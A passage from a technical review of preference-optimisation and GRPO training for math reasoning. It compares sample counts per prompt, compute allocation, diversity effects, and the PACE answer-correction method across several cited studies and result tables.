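|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| MATH | 46.1% | 49.1% | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Pang and colleagues also saw accuracy rise in each of four rounds with N = 30, although the last round added only half a point. Keeping the best version of the model, as *Building Math Agents* did, limits the damage from training too long. The steepest round-by-round fall in Rao and colleagues' experiments came at N = 2, when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

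### More rounds and longer answers

Extra rounds can help even without extra data. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat prompts and split a fixed total of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each led to higher scores and steadier training. Below a certain size, smaller rounds brought little further gain, and the team settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

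One suggested explanation for why frequent rounds help is that both the sampled answers and the reference policy come from a more recent model. This agrees with the evidence that preference pairs become less useful as the policy moves away from the model that generated them.

The drawback was that answers kept getting longer. Training on the model's own answers already had this effect in a single round, as two runs with the same prompts and the same ranking model, PairRM, show:

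| Source of the answers | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 1,623 | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| The model itself | 2,198 | 25.2% | 23.7% |

The raw win rate rose by 8.8 points, but the gain was 2.9 points after correcting for response length. Repeated rounds of training made responses even longer, and Shen and colleagues warn that this lengthening can eventually lower performance and prevent further progress.

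They think the DPO loss is partly responsible. A model's own answers to a prompt tend to be similar and highly probable, which makes them hard for a reward model to rank, and DPO may then give too much weight to unreliable differences. Their altered loss requires a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers when the reference policy already gives the chosen one a higher probability, and a narrower gap when it favours the rejected one. Pairs that the reward model and reference policy rank the same way therefore count for more.

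Longer answers are not in themselves a sign of collapse, and the experiment varied the number of rounds, not N. But if a reward model is biased towards length, picking the best answer from a larger pool would select for that bias more strongly. A pass/fail check in mathematics gives no direct credit for length. A policy whose answers grew too long would also hit the token limit and fail more often, so some of its longest answers would become rejected examples.

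### The dispute over a likelihood term

One response to likelihood displacement is the term Pang and colleagues added to keep chosen answers likely. The term gave their model a large gain on GSM8K but lowered the final scores in *Building Math Agents*, where the best model trained with it came from the second round instead of the third.

*Building Math Agents* argues that the term contributes to a collapse of the model's distribution, meaning a loss of diversity. Its evidence is that both chosen and rejected answers had higher log probabilities, which is consistent with a policy concentrating on fewer answers. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison did not measure the diversity of the answers.

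The four-answer example offers a simpler reason for the higher probabilities. Rewarding A raises h, which increases B's score twice as fast as A's. A term meant to protect the chosen answer can therefore also protect a rejected answer that resembles it.

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues started with a general chat model, whereas *Building Math Agents* had already trained its model on 510,000 worked solutions. When that earlier training was limited to 100 updates, its model benefited from the term too. A model that is already well trained on good solutions has less to gain from imitating them, and the term mainly limits how much further training can change it.

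The term also gave mixed results in *ECHO*. Li and colleagues added it to their per-token loss and trained Llama-2 on the driving data for nine passes. One token still absorbed 71% of the released probability, but only 2% of samples were degenerate. In some such runs, the dominant token appeared only after the end of the desired answer, where the likelihood term has no effect. Such a model would pass a short test of its output. On chat data, a run with the term did nearly as well as ordinary DPO, winning 64% of comparisons with the original model. The term can thus preserve the visible answer without removing the underlying shift.

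### Diversity and the role of N

Direct measurements of diversity in DPO runs are less worrying than the theory. In *Building Math Agents*, the trained model's pass@n matched the untrained model's beyond 16 attempts, with no visible narrowing of the range of problems it could solve.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) report in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the share of successful answers rose from 30.2% to 64.7% after DPO training on GSM8K. A measure they call supply@16, which appears to be the share of prompts with at least one success in 16 answers, rose from 87.2% to 93.3%.

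This is weaker evidence against diversity loss than it looks, because an answer counted as successful only if it put its result in a box, and the share of answers that did so rose from 42% to 98%. Among boxed answers, the success rate fell from about 72% to 66%, though the untrained model may have boxed its answers more often on easy problems. Learning the format could have hidden a loss in the variety of solutions. The experiment also compares the model only before and after DPO, not over several rounds.

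*Building Math Agents* gives an indirect sign that diversity fell, since MATH accuracy stalled in the third round unless the pool included answers from the previous model. The paper describes varied data as crucial, yet elsewhere suggests that diversity matters less in mathematics because correct solutions occupy a small part of the space of possible answers. These claims can both be true, because a finished model needs only one good solution to a problem, while the next training round needs prompts on which the policy both succeeds and fails.

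In theory, the effect of N on diversity depends on the scorer. When a reward model picks the best of N answers, the chosen answers come from a narrower group as N grows, so repeated rounds could reduce diversity faster. With a pass/fail verifier and a random choice among the passing answers, selection does not favour one correct solution over another at any N. A larger N also adds harder prompts to the training data, and training on them might even preserve the policy's ability to solve them occasionally.

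None of these studies isolates N as a cause of diversity loss. *Building Math Agents* trained with N = 6, 12 and 30 but compared those runs only on single-attempt accuracy. Rao and colleagues compared four values of N on accuracy and KL divergence, but either can change with or without a loss of diversity. To isolate the effect of N, an experiment would need to train at several values of N with the same number of pairs and updates, repeat each run with different seeds, and measure pass@n after every round. It would also need to check the format separately from the answer, so that better formatting was not mistaken for a wider range of solutions.

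## Other uses of the same compute: allocation across prompts and correction of failed answers

Developers can spend a fixed sampling budget on more answers per prompt, more prompts or more rounds. With a pass/fail verifier, two or three answers per prompt give the most preference pairs for the compute, provided there are enough prompts. Online reinforcement learning can benefit from many more answers per prompt because it trains on every answer. Rao and colleagues propose PACE, in which the model rewrites its failed answers after seeing the correct result. PACE scores about as well as DPO-R1 at N = 16 in roughly a fifth of the processing time. But it is only slightly more accurate than DPO-R1 at N = 2, which is at least as fast.

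### One budget split three ways

The total number of sampled answers is

$$C = B \times N \times M$$

where B is the number of prompts per update, N the number of answers per prompt and M the number of updates. For iterative DPO, which samples only once per round, B counts the prompts per round and M counts the rounds.

The table compares three ways to split 640,000 answers, the number DPO-R1 samples in one round at N = 16. The last two columns show how many mixed outcomes each split would give if every prompt had a pass rate of 0.2 or 0.05.

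| Prompts per update | Answers per prompt | Updates | Mixed outcomes, p = 0.2 | Mixed outcomes, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 40 | 38,900 | 22,400 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 40 | 94,200 | 29,700 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 160 | 94,200 | 29,700 |

Cutting N from 16 to 4 lets the same compute cover four times as many prompts. This more than doubles the number of mixed outcomes at a pass rate of 0.2, but increases it by only about a third at 0.05. The last two splits give the same count, but with 160 updates, the later answers come from a policy that has already learned from the earlier ones.

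Sampling two or three answers per prompt gives the most pairs per sampled answer for any mix of pass rates, if each prompt gives one pair and new prompts are available. The formula for mixed outcomes gives a probability of 2p(1 − p) with two answers and 3p(1 − p) with three, which is p(1 − p) pairs per answer in both cases. Each answer after the third adds less than that.

Applied to the yields that Rao and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, a budget of 640,000 answers would give roughly these numbers of pairs:

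| N | Prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 320,000 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 38,800 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 26,400 |
| 16 | 40,000 | 16,200 |

The estimates assume that the extra prompts resemble the original 40,000. A developer who needed only 16,200 pairs, as many as the N = 16 run produced, could get them at N = 2 from about 124,000 prompts, with 39% as many sampled answers.

The supply of problems with known answers limits this approach. Some public collections are large enough, but a developer with only the 7,500 MATH training problems would use them all after sampling 15,000 answers at N = 2. The remaining compute would have to go into more rounds or a larger N. Sampling at N = 2 would also produce pairs for fewer of the problems that the policy rarely solves.

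### When reading the prompt is expensive

A theoretical argument also favours covering more prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put an upper limit on the error in a policy's measured average reward. With m prompts and N answers to each, the part that comes from sampling is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mN}}$$

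If every answer takes the same amount of compute, the budget fixes mN and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as m grows, so the limit is lowest with one answer per prompt. More answers to the same prompt make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they give no information about the prompts left out.

The result changes if reading a prompt is costly. A language model processes the prompt once and stores the result, so all the answers to that prompt share the cost. Let c_read be the cost of reading a prompt and c_write the cost of writing one answer. Minimising the same limit then gives

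$$N^{*}=\max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{write}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

If reading a prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing an answer, the best N is 4. The best N reaches 16 only when reading takes 64 times as much. School mathematics has short questions and long solutions, so the formula gives N = 1. A task with a long document and a short answer could justify several answers per prompt.

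Tang and colleagues also give a version that takes account of how much rewards vary:

$$N^{*}\approx\max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{write}}}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{prompts}}}}\right\}$$

V_answers is the variance in reward between answers to the same prompt, and V_prompts is the variance in average reward between prompts. If a policy solves most problems either nearly always or nearly never, V_prompts is large relative to V_answers, which lowers the best N further.

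These formulas apply to measuring a fixed policy, and Tang and colleagues did not test them in training runs. With one answer per prompt, neither DPO nor GRPO could learn from a pass/fail score, because both need to compare answers to the same prompt. The argument therefore supports spreading samples across many prompts, but it does not give a value of N for training.

### Why larger groups can pay off in GRPO

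In online training, the best number of answers per prompt can be far higher. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to study how to divide the total C between prompts, answers and updates. Most of their GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either an easy or a hard set of mathematics problems. Before the runs, the model solved problems in the easy set 30% to 60% of the time, and problems in the hard set at most one time in 16.

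They tried between 8 and 2,048 answers per prompt and between 32 and 1,024 prompts per update. For each total budget, they looked for the N that gave the highest accuracy on 300 separate problems.

The best N rose with the budget and then levelled off. Runs with a small N improved quickly at first but plateaued early, while runs with a larger N kept improving for longer. With 32 prompts per update, the best N on the easy set rose to 512, and increasing N to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, the best N levelled off sooner, and an N of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller values did.

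Cheng and colleagues explain that harder problems favour smaller groups because much of a large group's compute goes to problems that the model still never solves, while smaller groups leave compute for more updates on the problems it has begun to solve. The best N also depends on the goal. Larger groups mainly increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four on the hard set, and the share with all four correct on the easy set.

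A large group gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the policy. Cheng and colleagues also point to interference, where learning from one problem undoes progress on another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. At the same total compute, problems progressed more evenly with groups of 128 than with groups of 8.

The number of prompts per update mattered less than N. On the easy set, accuracy varied by 9.2% across the values of N and by 1.9% across the numbers of prompts. On the hard set, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing N to suit the total budget, keeping the number of prompts per update as small as stable training allows, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

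Their results seem to conflict with the case for covering more prompts, but Tang and colleagues assume that every new prompt is a fresh draw, whereas these runs reused the same 5,000 or 6,000 problems many times. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of answers per update on the easy set, short runs did better with more prompts and long runs did better with more answers to each. The size of the problem set also limited the useful group size. Accuracy improved up to N = 512 with 6,000 problems, but with 500 it stopped improving at N = 256, and a larger group led to overfitting.

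The best N in these experiments does not carry over directly to DPO-R1. GRPO uses all 512 answers in a group, but DPO-R1 would use only two, so extra answers could not make its updates less noisy unless the developer also changed how the script builds pairs.

### Group size in other online runs

Other GRPO experiments give conflicting results on how much N matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during training. They report that sampling more answers per prompt did not change the final outcome. They ran GRPO until accuracy stopped improving, so N may still have affected how quickly the runs reached that point.

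Rao and colleagues also found no clear trend when they ran GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy was 33.4% at N = 2, 32.6% at N = 4, 34.8% at N = 8 and 34.3% at N = 16. The run was short, with one round on 7,500 problems.

Larger groups seemed to help more in content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or account breaks a written policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the group size N on two tasks at Meta. They do not name the metric behind the scores they report.

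| Answers per prompt | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The Task 2 result levelled off at 32 answers. The Task 1 result hardly changed between 8 and 16 answers, more than doubled between 32 and 64, and then fell. This uneven pattern may be due more to the training settings than to the number of answers.

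One possible cause is the effective batch size, the number of samples the model processes before each update. In a separate experiment on Task 1, Liu and colleagues raised it from 128 to 1,024, which increased recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. If the number of prompts per update stayed the same in the first experiment, larger groups also meant larger batches. Holding the batch size fixed while changing N would separate the two effects.

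### Stopping when a prompt has a pair

The splits so far give every prompt the same N. An adaptive rule samples more where the outcome is still uncertain. The simplest version for DPO-R1 would stop sampling a prompt as soon as it had one passing and one failing answer. With a limit of 16 answers, it would have the same chance of finding such a pair as always sampling 16.

| Pass rate | Average answers with early stopping | Chance of a pair |
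|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 11.3 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 15% |

Early stopping saves most of the compute on problems of medium difficulty and almost none on the hardest ones. Interpolating between the pair counts that Rao and colleagues measured on Llama gives an average of about 12 answers per prompt, a saving of about a quarter. The saving is modest because the rule would sample all 16 answers for the about 59% of prompts that never produced a pair at N = 16.

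Developers can save more compute by dropping such prompts before training. Liu and colleagues tested this on 677 examples from Task 1 with Qwen3-8B. They sampled six answers to each example at three temperatures and found 61 examples on which the answers disagreed. Training with GRPO on those 61 gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for training on all 677 and 0.79 for training only on the examples that the model always got right.

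This fits GRPO's need for groups with mixed outcomes. Selecting the examples required about 4,060 answers before training began. The selection also used the starting model, but the set of useful examples would change as the policy improved.

An adaptive rule can also abandon prompts on which the policy repeatedly fails, but then the policy never learns from them. PACE instead uses a little more compute on these prompts, in a different way.

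### How PACE corrects a failed answer

PACE stands for Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration. The clips problem from GSM8K, whose answer is 72, illustrates the method:

1. The policy writes two solutions. If both pass, the script drops the problem. If one passes and one fails, they form an ordinary preference pair.
2. Suppose both fail, with answers of 24 and 144. The script gives the policy the problem, the first failed solution and the reference answer, 72. The policy then writes a new step-by-step solution.
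3. The verifier checks that the new solution ends in 72. The script then removes the final answer and gives the policy the problem with only the remaining reasoning. The policy must reach 72 again, this time always picking its most probable next token.
4. If the new solution passes both checks, it becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is whichever of the two failed solutions the policy considered more probable.

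DPO then trains on this pair with the original problem as the prompt, so the policy learns to give the corrected solution without seeing the hint.

Rao and colleagues argue that the two solutions in such a pair differ mainly at the mistake, which should give a more precise signal than two unrelated attempts. To measure similarity, they used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector, and compared 1,000 corrected pairs with 1,000 pairs from DPO-R1 at N = 16. The corrected pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarities of the DPO-R1 pairs were spread over lower values.

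The published algorithm does not always pair a correction with the solution it corrects. It corrects the first of two failed solutions but uses the more probable of the two as the rejected answer in the pair. Both are independent samples from the same policy, so it rejects the second about half the time. It also tends to reject the shorter solution, because each extra token lowers a solution's total probability.

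Similar pairs may also be more prone to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one. Rao and colleagues do not report the log probability of the corrected answers during training, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### What the reasoning check can miss

The check in step 3 is meant to catch solutions constructed backwards from the known answer. But the result usually appears in the reasoning before the final line, so if the script removes only that line, the policy can pass the check by copying the result.

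An example from Rao and colleagues shows the problem. The task involves a purely imaginary number z = bi and a real number a, and the answer is √5. The correct algebra gives b = −1 and 2b = −a, so a = 2. The corrected solution instead has 2b = a, which implies a = −2, but it still gives a = 2. Its last calculation also gives √5, before the final answer line. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that PACE's corrections can contain minor logical errors.

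The check therefore tests whether a text leads the policy to the right answer, which is easier than testing whether every step is valid. Using a separate model to judge each step would be stricter but would use more compute.

### Two to three generations instead of sixteen

PACE always writes two solutions and adds a correction only when both fail. If f is the chance that both fail and a correction costs as much as an ordinary solution, the average cost per prompt is

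$$2+f$$

generations. For a prompt with pass rate p, f equals (1 − p)², so the cost is 2.01 at p = 0.9, 2.25 at p = 0.5 and 2.90 at p = 0.05. It never exceeds 3, which makes PACE at least 16/3 = 5.3 times cheaper than sampling 16 answers. As the policy improves, f falls and the cost moves towards 2.

This calculation leaves out the reasoning check, which needs another generation. Rao and colleagues treat the time for this check as negligible, which is reasonable if the policy writes only a final answer. If the policy wrote a full solution, the maximum would be 4 generations and the advantage over N = 16 would fall to a factor of four. The correction prompt is also longer than the original prompt because it contains a failed solution.

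The measured times include the whole process of sampling and building pairs, in relative units per prompt.

| Model | DPO-R1, N = 2 | PACE | DPO-R1, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.2 |

PACE was 4.2 to 5.2 times as fast as DPO-R1 at N = 16, close to the prediction. But DPO-R1 at N = 2 was 5.0 to 5.8 times as fast as at N = 16, so the whole saving comes from sampling fewer answers. The corrections are therefore worthwhile only if they improve accuracy over DPO-R1 at N = 2.

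The Llama times are also surprising. Doubling N from 2 to 4 doubled the time on this model, so writing corrections for even a quarter of the prompts should have increased it noticeably. Either Llama seldom failed twice, which is unlikely given its low test scores, or the corrections took much less time than the formula implies.

### Accuracy with corrected pairs

Accuracy in this table is the average over the same five mathematics tests as in the DPO-R1 comparison, after four rounds.

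| Model | DPO-R1, N = 2 | PACE | DPO-R1, N = 16 | PACE pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 22.2% | 20.7% | 6,197 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 10,717 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 57.6% | 56.9% | 9,028 |

On Llama, PACE scored 1.5 points above the N = 16 run but only 0.5 above the N = 2 run, and both of those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. All the gain over N = 2 comes from AMC23, a small test on which PACE scored 2.6 points higher. On the other four tests, the two methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

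On Qwen3-4B, PACE's gain over N = 2 also comes from AMC23, where it scored 4.7 points higher. On MATH500, PACE scored 83.1%, below the untrained model's 84.6%. On Qwen3-8B, PACE had the best average, and its advantage over N = 2 came mostly from a 4.5-point lead on Minerva. These gains all favour PACE, but they depend on different tests and are small enough that another training run could change them.

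Judging by the numbers of pairs, correction appears to work much better on some models than on others. If PACE got as many ordinary pairs as DPO-R1 did at N = 2, corrections supplied about 950 pairs per round on Llama (15% of the total), about 7,200 on Qwen3-4B (68%) and about 5,600 on Qwen3-8B (62%). These figures are rough because the policies differed after the first round.

On Llama, a third ordinary sample would probably have produced more pairs than correction did. Three samples give 1.5 times as many mixed outcomes as two, or about 7,900 pairs, and use no more compute than PACE does on a prompt where both samples fail. On the Qwen models, correction produced far more pairs than a third sample would have. Rao and colleagues did not test N = 3, which would be the closest comparison at equal compute.

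With 5,000 pairs each on Llama, PACE scored 21.9%, against 21.3% to 21.4% for DPO-R1 at the four values of N. This supports the paper's claim that the kind of pair matters as well as the number, but the difference is about half a point and the paper gives no error bars for it.

PACE also raised Llama's average outside mathematics to 55.2%, compared with 54.8% for DPO-R1 at N = 2. Most of this lead came from reasoning puzzles and programming, while PACE scored slightly lower on general knowledge and truthfulness.

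### Mixed results on a smaller model

On Qwen3-0.6B, the value of correction depended on whether the model reasoned at length before answering. These DPO runs also lasted only one round.

| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.3% | 34.1% |
| Thinking on | 37.6% | 40.6% | 39.9% | 40.6% |

With thinking off, PACE gained only 0.4 points over N = 2 and finished 2.2 points behind N = 16. With thinking on, it gained 3.0 points over N = 2 and matched the best DPO run. A small model may need the extra reasoning to turn a failed solution into a valid one. The number of corrections that passed the checks in each mode would help test this explanation, but Rao and colleagues do not report it.

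The paper describes PACE as approaching or matching the best large-budget result in every configuration. This fits the run with thinking on, but the 2.2-point gap with thinking off is larger than any difference between PACE and DPO-R1 at N = 16 on the three bigger models.

### The contribution of each part

Rao and colleagues removed or changed parts of PACE on Llama-3.1-8B, whose untrained score was 17.9%.

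| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full PACE | 22.2% |
| No corrections (DPO-R1 at N = 2) | 21.7% |
| Corrections without the reasoning check | 21.0% |
| Random rejected answers | 19.8% |
| Correction prompt without the failed solution | 18.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions | 11.0% |

Unchecked corrections gave a lower score than no corrections. Whether PACE helps may therefore depend on checking the corrections, although the differences of 0.5 and 0.7 points are close to the variation between repeated tests.

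Leaving the failed solution out of the correction prompt had a much larger effect. With only the problem and its answer in the prompt, accuracy fell almost to the untrained level. Rao and colleagues conclude that the policy must compare its error with the right answer to avoid inventing reasons for a known result. However, the prompt they print contains no instruction to make this comparison, and it instructs the policy not to explain why the previous attempt was wrong. The failed solution could help simply by providing a correct start that the policy can reuse.

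The size of this effect is puzzling, because corrections seem to make up only about 15% of Llama's pairs, and the ordinary pairs alone gave 21.7%. The simpler prompt may have let many more bad corrections through. Comparing the number of pairs in each version would show whether it did.

The supervised fine-tuning result is also hard to interpret, because this version dropped the ordinary pairs as well as the DPO loss. Rao and colleagues see the result as evidence that a policy needs the contrast between a corrected answer and a failed one, but the missing pairs could also explain it. Running DPO on the corrected pairs alone would isolate the effect of the loss.

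### Dependence on reference answers

DPO-R1 uses the reference answer only to judge solutions, whereas PACE also uses it to guide the correction. A wrong reference answer could therefore do more harm in PACE, because the correction step would prompt the policy to justify a false result.

The reasoning check seems to have prevented most of this harm in the test with corrupted labels, where 0 replaced the answer on a fifth of the prompts. PACE improved in every round, from 18.3% to 19.1%, 20.1% and 20.4%. After the fourth round, DPO-R1 scored 19.1% at N = 16 and 12.7% at N = 2. PACE's answers matched the false label on 4.9% of the corrupted prompts, only slightly more than the 4.3% for DPO-R1 at N = 2.

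That is about 390 bad pairs a round for PACE and 345 for DPO-R1 at N = 2. PACE also had more good pairs, so bad pairs made up 7% of its total, compared with 9% for DPO-R1. Such a small difference is unlikely to have caused a 7.7-point gap in accuracy. The N = 2 run may have been unusually bad, in which case this comparison exaggerates the benefit of correction.

The test also used 0 as the false answer, which is easy to reject because few problems have a plausible argument for it. A reference answer with a small arithmetic error would be easier to justify, and a correction that made the same error could pass both checks.

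Correct solutions that the verifier rejects cause a different problem. If the policy twice gives the right answer as a decimal and the verifier accepts only a fraction, DPO-R1 at N = 2 would drop the prompt, while PACE would have the policy "correct" a valid solution and then train the policy to prefer the new version. A developer would need to check for these false rejections on the hardest prompts, where both samples fail most often, before using the corrections.

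PACE also has no direct equivalent for chat, where a reward model scores answers and there is no single reference answer. For code, the output of a failed test might guide the correction, but Rao and colleagues tested the training method only on mathematics and list code as future work.

The PACE evaluation includes only DPO-R1 and, on the smallest model, GRPO as baselines. It omits earlier methods such as STaR and RestEM, which train on a model's successful solutions, and Self-Refine, which improves an answer at inference time. Human-written solutions, like those Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, would be another useful comparison. Using them as the chosen answers wherever both samples fail would show whether the policy gains anything from writing the correction itself.
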